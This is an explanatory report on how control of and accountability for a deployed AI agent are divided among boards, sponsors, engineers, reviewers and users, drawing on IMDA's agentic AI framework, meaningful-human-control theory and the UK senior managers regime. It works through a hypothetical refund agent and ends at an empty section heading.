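# Human control of an AI system across an organisation: who is accountable, from executives to individual users

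## What do human control and accountability mean when many people run an AI system?

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to understand what an AI system is doing, foresee what it will do and change it. Accountability is their duty to explain their own part in it to someone who can judge them. Lawmakers and expert bodies ask for both. The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a primary safeguard, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). In the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), an expert group listed seven requirements, beginning with "human agency and oversight" and ending with accountability.

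Human control and accountability are harder to picture when many people share them than when one person operates one machine. In a company that uses AI to pay its invoices, for example, directors approved the project, a manager runs it, engineers configured the system, security staff guard it, and clerks work with its output all day. Each of them can affect some of what the system does, and each may have to answer for some of it.

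### The people who run a deployed system

The organisation that puts an AI system to use under its own authority is the deployer. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, sorts the people inside a deployer into decision makers, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. That is too coarse for working out who answers for what, because a board member lands in the same group as a department head, and a clerk who merely reads an output in the same group as a specialist whose job is to approve it. A finer list has six entries:

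- The board of directors sets the goals for AI, decides which uses to permit and settles how problems reach the top.
- The senior sponsor is the executive whom the organisation names as answerable for an AI system, or for its use of AI as a whole.
- The use-case owner is the manager answerable for one particular use, such as paying invoices.
- Product and security teams design, build, test and monitor the system and protect it from attack.
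- The reviewer checks, approves or overrides the system's outputs or actions.
- The individual user works with the system or its output, at a job or in private life.

PwC Singapore, an accounting and consulting firm, gave IMDA an example of how it divides responsibility for a system that drafts research sections for internal reports. A use-case owner confirms that the purpose is legitimate and stays accountable for responsible use. A technology risk team advises on controls such as access rights. The unit that built the system, rather than its users, chooses the models, writes the prompts and handles updates. The users, who know the subject, check each draft for accuracy and completeness before anyone relies on it.

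In that last step the users are also the reviewers, which is common. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight positions as roles rather than individuals. It gives the example of a radiologist who uses diagnostic software, overrides a wrong result and reports the pattern to others higher up, acting as both user and overseer within the same few minutes.

### Control over a system, and control over people

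Grote, Parker and Crowston, in *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, take their definition of control from psychology. A person has control in a situation when she understands what is happening and can influence it in ways she can predict. Understanding, foresight and influence are separate abilities, and people often have one without the others. For example, a night guard who can switch a system off cannot tell whether he should, and an auditor may fully understand past errors but have no way to prevent new ones.

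All three failed together in the Boeing 737 MAX. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (the privacy authority for EU institutions), recounts how the aircraft's software adjusted the tail stabiliser without the pilot's command. The software, which was ordinary automation rather than AI, sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had little information or training to help them understand why, and they hesitated or struggled to override it. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, with qualified pilots in the cockpit.

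Control is even rarer when a system learns from data, including among its makers. Google's image-recognition software once labelled Black people as gorillas, and the company reportedly responded by blocking the category. The engineers could influence what the software did, but they may not have understood the fault. Grote and colleagues note that it remained unclear whether the engineers could not find a fuller repair or had not been given the resources to look for one.

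In management, "control" means constraining what other people do, through rules, targets and rewards, so that their behaviour serves the organisation's goals. A director can have a great deal of managerial control but almost no control over an AI system. She can dismiss the head of product but could not say what the software will do with tomorrow's invoices. A junior engineer who can rewrite the system's instructions in a minute may manage nobody. The director's orders reach the system through people like that engineer, so their effect depends on how well those people understand the system and carry the orders out. Grote and colleagues distinguish the two meanings and use "control over AI systems" only for the engineer's kind.

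### What it takes to be accountable

"Accountability" is a vaguer word in ordinary use, often used simply as praise. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union, Bovens tried to define it narrowly enough to test. His shortest definition is "the obligation to explain and justify conduct". His full definition describes a relationship between an actor and a "forum", meaning whoever is entitled to hear the account. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences.

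Suppose an invoice system pays a supplier twice. The use-case owner is the actor and the finance director is the forum. The owner has to explain what happened and why she thought the arrangements were good enough. If she could choose not to explain, this would not meet the definition of accountability. The finance director can question her about why nobody noticed, and can conclude that she was careless or that she did all anyone could. She may then face a disciplinary measure, a poor appraisal, or no consequences.

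Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability requires possible consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require possible consequences, because without them an actor is only passing on information, but the consequences need not actually follow. He avoids the word "sanctions" because an ombudsman in many countries can get people redress without being able to punish anyone, and a forum may also approve of what it hears and reward it.

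The definition excludes several things that companies like to describe as accountability. Publishing documentation about an AI system is transparency, which is useful to a forum but does not oblige any forum to scrutinise the documentation. Consulting customers before a launch is participation. A private resolve to behave well does not qualify either because, as Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) argue in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, nobody outside can question someone who answers only to himself.

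Accountability also looks backwards, whereas a person controlling a system acts on what it is doing now or will do next. The two are connected because people who expect to be questioned later behave differently beforehand. Bovens therefore calls accountability a form of control, but he means managerial control, which steers people. If a system pays the wrong supplier, its owner's expectation of having to explain the error to the finance director can affect the system only if the owner is able to intervene in it.

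The forum a person answers to depends on their role. A board answers to regulators and shareholders, and sometimes to a court. A senior sponsor answers to the board, and an employee to a manager. Middle managers hear accounts from their staff and give accounts to their own superiors. A doctor, engineer or other licensed professional answers to an employer and also to a professional body, which can discipline members for conduct their employer accepted. Someone using a chatbot at home to plan a holiday has no forum for most purposes.

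Several bodies may therefore demand an account of the same event. If a hospital doctor accepts a wrong reading from diagnostic software, the hospital may ask whether she followed its procedure, a disciplinary tribunal may ask whether her work met professional standards, and a court may ask whether she or the hospital broke the law. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. Each body applies its own criteria, and they may reach different verdicts. He pairs it with the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to a result that outsiders cannot work out whom to ask.

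### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Two neighbouring words cause trouble, and more of it across borders. Bovens observed in 2007 that French, German, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese had no exact equivalent of "accountability" and did not yet separate it from "responsibility". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose AI principles include one on accountability, distinguishes three terms in the OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*:

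| Term | The OECD's meaning |
|---|---|
| Accountability | An ethical, moral or other expectation that guides conduct and lets people explain the reasons for their decisions; after a bad outcome, also acting to do better in future |
| Responsibility | A causal link between an actor and an outcome, in legal or non-legal contexts; it can carry moral expectations too |
| Liability | Adverse legal implications of someone's action or inaction |

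The OECD describes accountability more loosely than Bovens does, because it specifies no forum and no consequences. Bovens's account is more useful for checking whether a particular manager is accountable.

A person can have accountability, responsibility or liability without the other two. If a new use-case owner takes over the invoice system on Monday and learns that it paid a supplier twice the previous Friday, she is accountable because she now has to explain the error to the finance director. She did not cause the error, so she is not causally responsible, and nobody has a legal claim against her, so she is not liable. The engineer who chose the faulty setting is responsible, but if he has left the firm, he may not have to answer to anyone. Bovens saw the same thing in public bodies, where people often move on before it becomes clear that their ideas did not work.

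Someone can also be legally accountable without being morally responsible. Novelli and colleagues give the example of strict liability, under which legal consequences follow without proof of fault.

### In the loop and on the loop

Most discussions of human control use a metaphor to describe the human's role. A person in the loop approves each action before it takes effect, while a person on the loop watches the system work and can intervene. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human prevents accidents, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises grave acts, and to machine learning, where human corrections become training data.

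*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. In the invoice company, a clerk who approves each payment is in the loop, an engineer who watches a dashboard for odd payments is on it, and the board is over it. The same work ranks in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest, but warns that it turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. On-the-loop control depends on vigilance, which also fades, and a person over the loop learns late about harm to individuals.

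Baum and Laux, whose taxonomy *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts, would reject that ranking because they think the positions differ in kind. A person in the loop is a component of the process, which yields no output without her. A person on the loop stands outside the process and can correct it, and Baum and Laux call only this oversight. Both camps worry about human approvers who wave everything through, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. It still matters in practice, because on Baum and Laux's definition adding an approval step does not by itself add oversight. The EDPS reaches a similar view and warns against using the added human to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

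In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues for dropping the loop metaphor for complex systems. Writing about the US Department of Defense, he says the metaphor helped with simpler, linear systems, but that finding a human somewhere in or on the loop now mainly reassures people that humans are accountable in the end.

### When the system acts between human checks

These terms are hardest to apply to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over several steps and take actions, such as issuing payments or changing records. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses the broader term "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that work over long periods with minimal human supervision.

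*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent filing an employee's receipts from a business trip. The agent plans the steps, reads the amount and vendor from each photographed receipt, and submits the claim through the company's software. If the software flags a hotel bill as above the nightly limit, the agent may stop and ask whether to look up the expense policy, then carry on. The employee has made one request and answered one question, and the agent has taken the other steps without her approval.

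Approval can take several forms. IMDA describes a range of arrangements in which a human approves every action, only significant steps, only critical steps and failures, or nothing, with an audit afterwards. Anthropic's coding tool has a mode in which the user reviews and edits a whole plan before the work begins, so she judges the strategy rather than each step. The work is harder for her to follow if the agent then passes parts of it to other agents working in parallel.

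A deployer can mix these arrangements within one system. Dayos, a Singapore software company, uses an agent to handle internal IT requests. It sorted the requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether the mistake could be undone and whether human review was realistic. For about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, the agent proposes a fix and the employee who made the request confirms or objects. No engineer takes part, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and a qualified engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. In the largest group, the employee is the only human check before the agent acts, but that employee wants the problem fixed and may not see confirming the fix as oversight.

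People also drift from being in the loop to being on it. CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, a page of the British investment professionals' society, relays usage figures for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. New users let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Experienced users do so in more than 40%, but they also interrupt it more often. The figures don't show whether those interruptions catch the errors that matter.

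People only partly control when they can step in. Anthropic reports that users interrupt Claude only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude checks in about twice as often. Those pauses give people a chance to intervene, but EDPS cautions against relying on them, since a system may register high uncertainty and still continue unless its designers built in a way to hand over to a person. IMDA notes that agents can also act too fast for anyone to detect an unauthorised action before it does harm.

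### Who answers, and who can act

Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, and about 40% of students came out below their teachers' predictions. Ofqual had an External Advisory Group, but EDPS reports that the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a different failure at a ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. When the shop denied someone food, no identifiable person bore effective responsibility. Grote and colleagues argue that control and accountability should match. One can test this for any system in use by asking whether the people who must answer for it are the people who can affect what it does.

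## How can control be spread from executives to individual users?

Discussions of human control often confuse an AI system's level of autonomy, meaning how much it does without a human, with how control is divided among people. The level of autonomy is a poor guide to who holds which part of the control.

Suppose an online retailer uses an AI agent to handle 4,000 refund requests a day. The agent reads the customer's message and photographs, checks the order against the returns policy, and pays or declines most requests of up to £150 on its own. It passes about 200 larger or suspicious requests a day to a team of five reviewers.

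### How much the agent does alone

The arrangements that IMDA describes for approving an agent's actions form four named levels. The right-hand column applies them to the retailer.

| IMDA's level | When the agent needs approval | The refund agent at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Before every action | A clerk approves each step of all 4,000 cases |
| Agent and human collaborate | At significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment; the human can also pause the agent or take over at any time | The agent checks orders alone, and a clerk approves each payment |
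| Agent operates, human approves | Only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount | A clerk approves refunds above £150 |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though someone may audit its actions later | The agent pays every refund, and an auditor samples them the next day |

The retailer uses the third arrangement for large and suspicious refunds and the fourth for the rest. IMDA treats these levels as part of an agent's autonomy, meaning how freely it can decide how to reach a goal. It distinguishes autonomy from "action-space", which is what the agent's tools and permissions let it do. If the refund agent could read orders but had no access to the payment system, it could not pay refunds at any of these levels.

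None of the four levels specifies who "the human" is. The agent has the same autonomy whether a temporary clerk or the head of returns approves refunds above £150. Even when nobody approves anything, somebody chose the returns policy and somebody can cut off the agent's access to the bank. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) observe in *Let Me Take Over* that the human in the loop is often a larger group. They also discuss "human in command", which is much like a person over the loop.

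### Tracking and tracing

The most developed theory of how control can be spread over many people came out of the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group, began arguing for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Many states adopted the phrase, partly because people without technical knowledge could understand it, according to *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024). Nobody had yet worked out in detail what such control required.

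In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control. They built on a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold people responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see an excellent reason to go into the street and help a stranger but be unable to do it. She is excused because her decision process does not respond well enough to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same test to processes that run through machines and through several people.

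Under their tracking condition, a system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The test is what the system would do if the facts, or people's reasons, were different, because good results do not prove that it meets the condition. Their example is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly but relied on the snow in the background of most wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

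The refund agent could fail in the same way. If most past frauds involved very short messages, it might learn to decline claims for being short rather than for being fraudulent. Its record could look good for months, even if an honest customer who wrote three words about a broken kettle was refused a refund.

The reasons have to belong to humans, though not necessarily to the operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also count the reasons of designers, programmers, legislators and policymakers, so people far from the action can have control. Their theory allows bad reasons too. On their account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack still has control of it, and directors who wanted the refund agent to wear down customers with valid claims would have control of the agent. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* takes a stricter view, requiring a system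 to track normative reasons, which are considerations that really do count for or against an action. The permissive view has an advantage for working out who should answer, because directors who got the unfair system they wanted cannot claim that it was out of control.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who helps design or use the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame her for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave the moral decisions to commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility for those decisions but overestimate the weapon. None of them meets the condition, even though none intends any misuse. The retailer would have the same gap if its engineers knew that the agent misjudged photographs of damage but assumed that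 reviewers caught the errors, while the head of returns accepted responsibility for refunds but believed that the agent read photographs well.

Philosophers usually apply tracing to one person over time. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when she crashes, but her responsibility goes back to her decision to drink. When a machine is involved, responsibility may go back to somebody else. A pilot ought to check in advance whether the aircraft's collision-avoidance system will let him do what he should, but he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of that check. If he was not at fault for missing a defect, they may be responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy. At the retailer, a reviewer would need some way to find out whether pressing "decline" stops the payment.

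A company cannot meet these conditions just by naming someone. Abbink and colleagues similarly argue that the law cannot declare a person to be in control just to hold her accountable, and that she has to be in control by some independent test.

### Distant plans and immediate intentions

Several people's reasons may influence the same system, and those reasons may conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, examined this in cars that can switch between manual and automated driving. They ordered reasons by how closely each one influences the system's behaviour. A driver's intention to brake now is very close, her plan to get home is more distant, and traffic laws and social values are more distant still. Distant reasons tend to come earlier and be more complex. People can break them down into closer ones, as when a driver divides her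 journey home into turns and changes of speed.

An intention's distance from a system's behaviour matters only relative to that of other intentions or plans. A vehicle on Mars may take about 14 minutes to respond to someone on Earth, but the intention to steer away from a crater is still closer to the vehicle's behaviour than the plan for the mission is.

The ordering allows for controllers who never operate the system directly. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think that several parties can control one system at once, and that these can include a company or a state. But distant reasons affect behaviour only through nearer ones, which seriously constrains executives. If the retailer's board wants the firm to treat customers generously, the head of returns has to turn that wish into a rule, such as accepting returns for 30 days. An engineer then has to put the rule into the agent's instructions,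 and the agent has to apply it to a particular kettle. If any of these steps fails, the board's wish has no effect on the customer. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, applies the ordering to automated vehicles, where a wish for caution can become a low maximum speed and a larger distance from other traffic.

When reasons conflict, an organisation has to choose whether the nearer or the more distant one should win. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a sample rule, under which a system follows the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. In their example, a driver called John wants to pass an accident and go home, but his car pulls over and tells him to help, because the duty to rescue is more distant than his plan. They present this as one possible policy and accept that another might favour nearer reasons and give users more freedom. Under the sample rule, the refund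 system would block a reviewer who wanted to pay a bereaved customer on day 34, while the alternative would let her. The retailer's choice of policy therefore affects how control is divided between its head of returns and its reviewers.

The ordering also shows how a system can become more autonomous and better controlled at the same time. In 2016 a Tesla in "autopilot" mode hit a lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was responsive to his immediate intentions, since it would have slowed if he had braked, but not to his plan to arrive safely. Its sensors did not recognise the lorry, and it did not stop when he ignored its warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that better automation, rather than more human intervention, can sometimes increase meaningful human control.

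### Control shared before a pilot takes off

Armed forces already spread control over many people, even when a human pilot releases the weapon. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) argues that any analysis of autonomous weapons should start from how militaries select and attack targets. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, she draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners and follows an F-16 pilot whose task is to bomb a military compound.

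Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target compound, its coordinates, an estimate of collateral damage, a recommended mix of weapons and a weather forecast. Military staff, including intelligence personnel, legal advisers and the commander, have already vetted the target. The night is cloudy with heavy rain, so the pilot will probably never see the compound. She flies to where the satellite-guided bomb can reach it, the bomb's computer suggests when to release, and she presses the switch. She does not gather intelligence or analyse the law at any point. Other people may have to find out afterwards what the bomb did.

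A pilot on her own seems to control very little. Article 36 has argued that pressing a "fire" button in response to a computer prompt, without awareness, is not human control in any substantive sense. Ekelhof would ask how the military organisation ensures control over critical decisions, and thinks that asking about the pilot may be a mistake. Several people make those decisions at different points, some of them before anyone has considered which weapon to use.

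Her example applies only partly to AI agents. The mission's planners examined one fixed compound, whereas directors who approve a refund agent examine a policy that the agent will apply to thousands of cases they haven't seen. This is closer to what Ekelhof calls dynamic targeting, in which targets appear too late for full planning and people have to judge them as they arise. When planners know less about individual cases, the outcome depends more on the person or system handling them.

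Writers on autonomous weapons disagree about how much human control planning can provide. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, holds that in many situations states may lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input, provided that they follow steps like NATO's and that humans decide when and how to use the weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) think it too permissive to place meaningful control with commanders at the planning stage.

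Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept Roorda's point that a controller can be far away in space and time, but they doubt that following a procedure makes a commander understand the weapon. To understand it, she would have to consider, among other things, its accuracy, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, whether her staff could switch it off at once and how well trained its operators were. The same doubt applies to a board that approves an AI agent after a twenty-minute presentation.

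### Layers of control

Control can also be divided by the kind of mechanism. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses a framework that Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum developed for autonomous weapons. The framework has governance, socio-technical and engineering layers, each with mechanisms that work before, during or after deployment.

At the retailer, the governance layer would include the directors' decision to let an agent pay refunds and their demand for a yearly audit. The socio-technical layer would include the reviewers, their training and the procedure for unusual cases. The engineering layer would include a £150 cap in the payment software. Engineers set the cap before launch, it blocks larger payments while the agent is running, and a log later shows what it blocked.

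Meeting one requirement can take work in every layer. The Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021) applies the three layers to the human oversight article in the draft EU AI Act. That article required overseers to understand a high-risk system's capacities and limitations. In the technical layer, this requires engineers who can accurately describe what the system can and cannot do. A reviewer's understanding of the refund agent would depend partly on whether someone had written such a description.

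Manheim and Homewood class governance as oversight rather than control. For them, control is operational, takes place before or during a system's use, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight, which includes setting policy and reviewing past actions, detects failures, remedies them or gives people incentives to avoid them. It can prevent a failure only by triggering some form of control. If the retailer's auditors discover a run of bad refunds, the refunds will continue until somebody changes or stops the agent.

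Manheim and Homewood concede that whether people are in the loop or overseeing the system can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. For example, human quality inspectors on an automated production line are in the loop if they count as part of the system, but are overseeing it if they don't. The refund reviewers fit either description. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice to management but want the company to state clearly how the supervision works, because the choice can affect how people run the system.

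### What each group decides in Singapore's framework

Singapore's guidance is more specific about who does what. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the first version in January 2026, and IMDA published version 1.5 in May. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. IMDA divides an organisation into four groups as an example, since companies differ, and lists these tasks for each group.

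| Group | Who belongs to it | What they decide or do |
|---|---|---|
| Key decision makers | Board members, top executives, department leaders | Set goals for agents; define permitted uses and limits on data access; set the approach to risk and escalation |
| Product teams | Product managers, designers, engineers | Define the design, feature controls and phased rollouts; build, test and monitor agents; educate users |
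| Cybersecurity teams | Security chiefs, security specialists, penetration testers | Define baseline security guardrails and templates; run mock attacks and model threats |
| Users | Anyone who uses agents' output towards an organisational goal | Use agents responsibly; attend training; comply with policies; report problems promptly |

The first three groups set or define something, while users only have duties, though using an agent responsibly takes some judgement. But elsewhere in the framework, IMDA suggests letting users set some of their own boundaries, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

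Some users already have considerable control. Engineers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, use a coding agent called CodeBuddy, which by default can read files freely but needs approval to edit them. Approval to edit lasts for one session, but approval to run a command can be permanent for a project. Users and organisations can set default permissions to suit each project's risks, and a suspicious command can require fresh approval even if the user has approved similar ones.

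### The refund agent, role by role

For the retailer, it is more useful to ask what each person can decide, see and stop, and how long that takes. One plausible arrangement would be:

| Role | Can decide | Can see | Can stop | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Whether an agent may pay refunds; how much loss is acceptable | A quarterly report | The whole project, by resolution | Up to three months; days in an emergency |
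| Senior sponsor (chief operating officer) | Budget and staffing; whether to launch or suspend | A monthly summary and serious incidents | The whole agent, by instructing engineers | About an hour after hearing of a problem |
| Use-case owner (head of returns) | The returns policy and the £150 limit | Daily totals, complaints and reviewers' overrides | Any category of refund, by instructing engineers | The same day |
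| Product team | The agent's instructions, tests and alerts | Live logs of every case | The whole agent or any function | Five minutes after an alert |
| Security team | Which data and payment systems the agent can reach | Access logs and signs of attack | The agent's access to payments | Five minutes after an alert |
| Reviewer | Whether to pay a refund that the agent has passed to her | That case, with its photographs | That refund | Before the money moves |
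| Individual user (customer-service clerk) | How to explain a decision; whether to report it | Cases that customers ask about | Nothing directly | Whenever someone reads the report |

The customer is an individual user as well. She sees only her own case, and can accept the decision or contest it.

The last column matters because the agent keeps working while people decide. At a steady pace, it handles about 14 requests in five minutes, 170 in an hour and 360,000 in a quarter. The board and the engineers can both stop the whole agent, but only the engineers can do so before it has handled hundreds more requests. A reviewer is faster still because the agent waits for her. However, she decides on only one refund at a time, and the value of her review depends on how well she checks each one. When no reviewer is on duty, the retailer could follow IMDA's advice to deny an action by default if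 human supervisors are unreachable.

Suppose that at nine on Saturday morning an update makes the agent start refunding worn clothes, which the policy excludes. Nearly all these refunds are below £150, so the reviewers do not see them, and total spending rises too little to trigger an alert. A clerk notices within the hour and files a report, which the product team reads at nine on Monday. By then the agent has handled about 8,000 requests. The engineers stop it in five minutes. Almost all the delay came from waiting for the clerk's report to reach someone who could act on it, so a direct line from clerks to the engineer on call would have helped far more than a faster off switch. Manheim and Homewood regard the ability to detect failures as essential to oversight. The retailer had that ability, but the clerk who detected the failure had no power to intervene.

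### How far the word "continuum" fits

An arrangement like this could be called a continuum of control, running from the boardroom to the service desk. The word is accurate for the reasons involved. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe their ordering of reasons as a continuous space in which any classes are just a convenience, and another plan could always fit between a wish for generous service and a decision about a kettle. Thinking of a continuum also corrects the habit of looking only at the person nearest the machine, as Ekelhof wanted.

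A person either has the authority to take a particular action, such as approving a £600 refund, or does not. IMDA advises that users should not be able to give an agent greater permissions than they have themselves, so a clerk who is not allowed to see customers' bank details could not let the agent fetch them for her. Senior staff do not automatically have all the powers of the people below them. The chief operating officer can suspend the agent but may not have the login needed to decline a single refund.

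Roles can also overlap. In a smaller shop, the head of returns might hold two roles by reviewing difficult cases herself every afternoon. An engineer who tells the agent to be lenient with loyal customers is also making returns policy.

Tracing is the hardest condition to meet when control is spread, because it requires at least one person who both understands the system and recognises that she may have to answer for it. A hundred people who each understand a hundredth of the system do not meet this requirement. Spreading control can improve tracking, since more people's reasons can influence the system, but it can weaken tracing, since each person may assume that a colleague has the full picture. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that people in the chain are able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to identify who is to blame afterwards.

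A smooth line from top to bottom also hides the difference between managerial control over people and control over the agent. Manheim and Homewood quote a definition of control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". A board that can shut down the refund agent seems to meet this definition, even though Manheim and Homewood would call the board's work oversight. But the board can shut down the agent only by giving orders to employees, so the upper part of the line is mostly managerial control.

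## Is one accountable senior sponsor enough?

Suppose the retailer's refund agent wrongly refuses 500 customers. The engineers followed the returns policy, the head of returns never saw the agent's instructions, and the refused claims never reached the reviewers. Each can explain their own part, but nobody is accountable for the overall result. Many organisations try to prevent this by naming one executive as the system's senior sponsor.

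### The case for one name

The retailer has the problem of many hands. The political theorist Dennis Thompson introduced the phrase in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He thought it was difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for a government's decisions.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six known patients between 1985 and 1987. Faulty code, weak testing, the lack of hardware safety locks that earlier models had, and the manufacturer's slow response to hospital reports all contributed. Nissenbaum also described three other barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim the rights of owners while disclaiming liability.

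A senior sponsor can resolve some of these problems because she has powers that nobody below her has. The retailer's chief operating officer can delay the launch, pay for a sixth reviewer, and make the engineers and the returns staff compare what each assumes about the other. The board also knows whom to call. If she knows that it will question her about wrongly refused customers, she has a reason to ask before launch whether anyone checks refusals.

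The political argument for naming one accountable senior person came from British banking. In 2013, after the 2008 financial crisis, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. A named person with a written list of duties can't easily make either excuse.

### Named managers in British finance

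The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) came out of that inquiry and began in 2016. A financial firm must normally get a regulator's approval before appointing someone to a senior management function, and a written statement sets out her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority can act against her for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

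The regime does not make one executive accountable for AI, although people often cite it as a model for doing so. The regulators told Parliament's Treasury Committee that firms did not need a dedicated senior manager for AI. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, expects attention to fall on the head of operations, who usually runs technology, and on the chief risk officer. But managers in charge of credit applications, insurance claims or complaints also remain responsible for the AI tools in their own areas, and the law firm thinks they are unlikely to avoid that responsibility by blaming the head of IT. A bank that uses AI widely could therefore have many senior managers accountable for it.

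It is less clear what a senior manager has to do, but past cases about ordinary computer systems give some guidance. TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new platform in 2018, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its main supplier properly. From cases like this, Addleshaw Goddard infers that a senior manager should consider carefully what an AI tool is for, what it depends on, how staff tested it and how well it performs afterwards.

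The firm's own hypothetical case shows the limits of that guidance. A manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot, although advisers have warned her that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly for reasons nobody can yet fix. She puts imperfect safeguards in place. Decisions now take two days instead of a month, and 95% of customers get the same result as before, but the tool fails the other 5% badly. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable but considers the matter arguable. At the retailer, a 5% failure rate would mean 200 bad decisions a day, so it matters a great deal whether her duty was only to choose a sensible tool or also to notice quickly that it was failing some customers.

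The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) reports that firms and other respondents to a consultation thought the existing rules were enough. But in January 2026 the Treasury Committee concluded that the regulators' approach gave firms "little practical clarity", according to the law firm HFW. Another law firm, HCR Law, asked whether a senior manager needs to understand a tool's more complex features or only the general idea of it.

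The FCA replied in October with examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). The examples cover governance and accountability, the treatment of customers, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, said they shed little light on what the regulator expects, as Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reports. In late November the FCA reminded firms that the business and its senior managers keep the regulatory obligations when they use AI agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). The reminder makes clear that a manager cannot blame the agent, but it does not establish how much checking she must do.

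There is little evidence that the regime works. In *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the UK government says ten years of experience have shown that several statutory requirements add cost without improving governance or conduct. It wants to halve the burden while keeping individual accountability. Its consultation drew 58 responses, many from firms that bear the cost. Their answers are useful evidence about paperwork, but they cannot show whether naming a responsible manager reduced harm to customers.

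Personal accountability may also make executives too cautious. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Treasury Committee appears to have heard that worry about individual liability was holding back AI in some areas. Customers lose out when a manager protects herself by refusing a tool that would have served most of them better.

### Two kinds of named official in Australia

Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, in force since September 2024, requires federal agencies to designate accountable officials. These officials answer for how their agency carries out the policy and report new high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency, which wrote the policy. An agency can give the job to one person, split it between several or assign it to the chair of a committee.

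An accountable official could do all of this well without knowing much about any particular system. A second version of the policy, which took effect in December 2025 and which agencies have been phasing in, adds an accountable owner for each use of AI it covers. If a benefits agency used AI to sort claims, its accountable official would answer for whether the agency kept a register of such systems and followed the policy, and the owner would answer for the claims system itself. The change suggests that the policy's drafters did not think a senior official was enough.

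### What a sponsor cannot know or do

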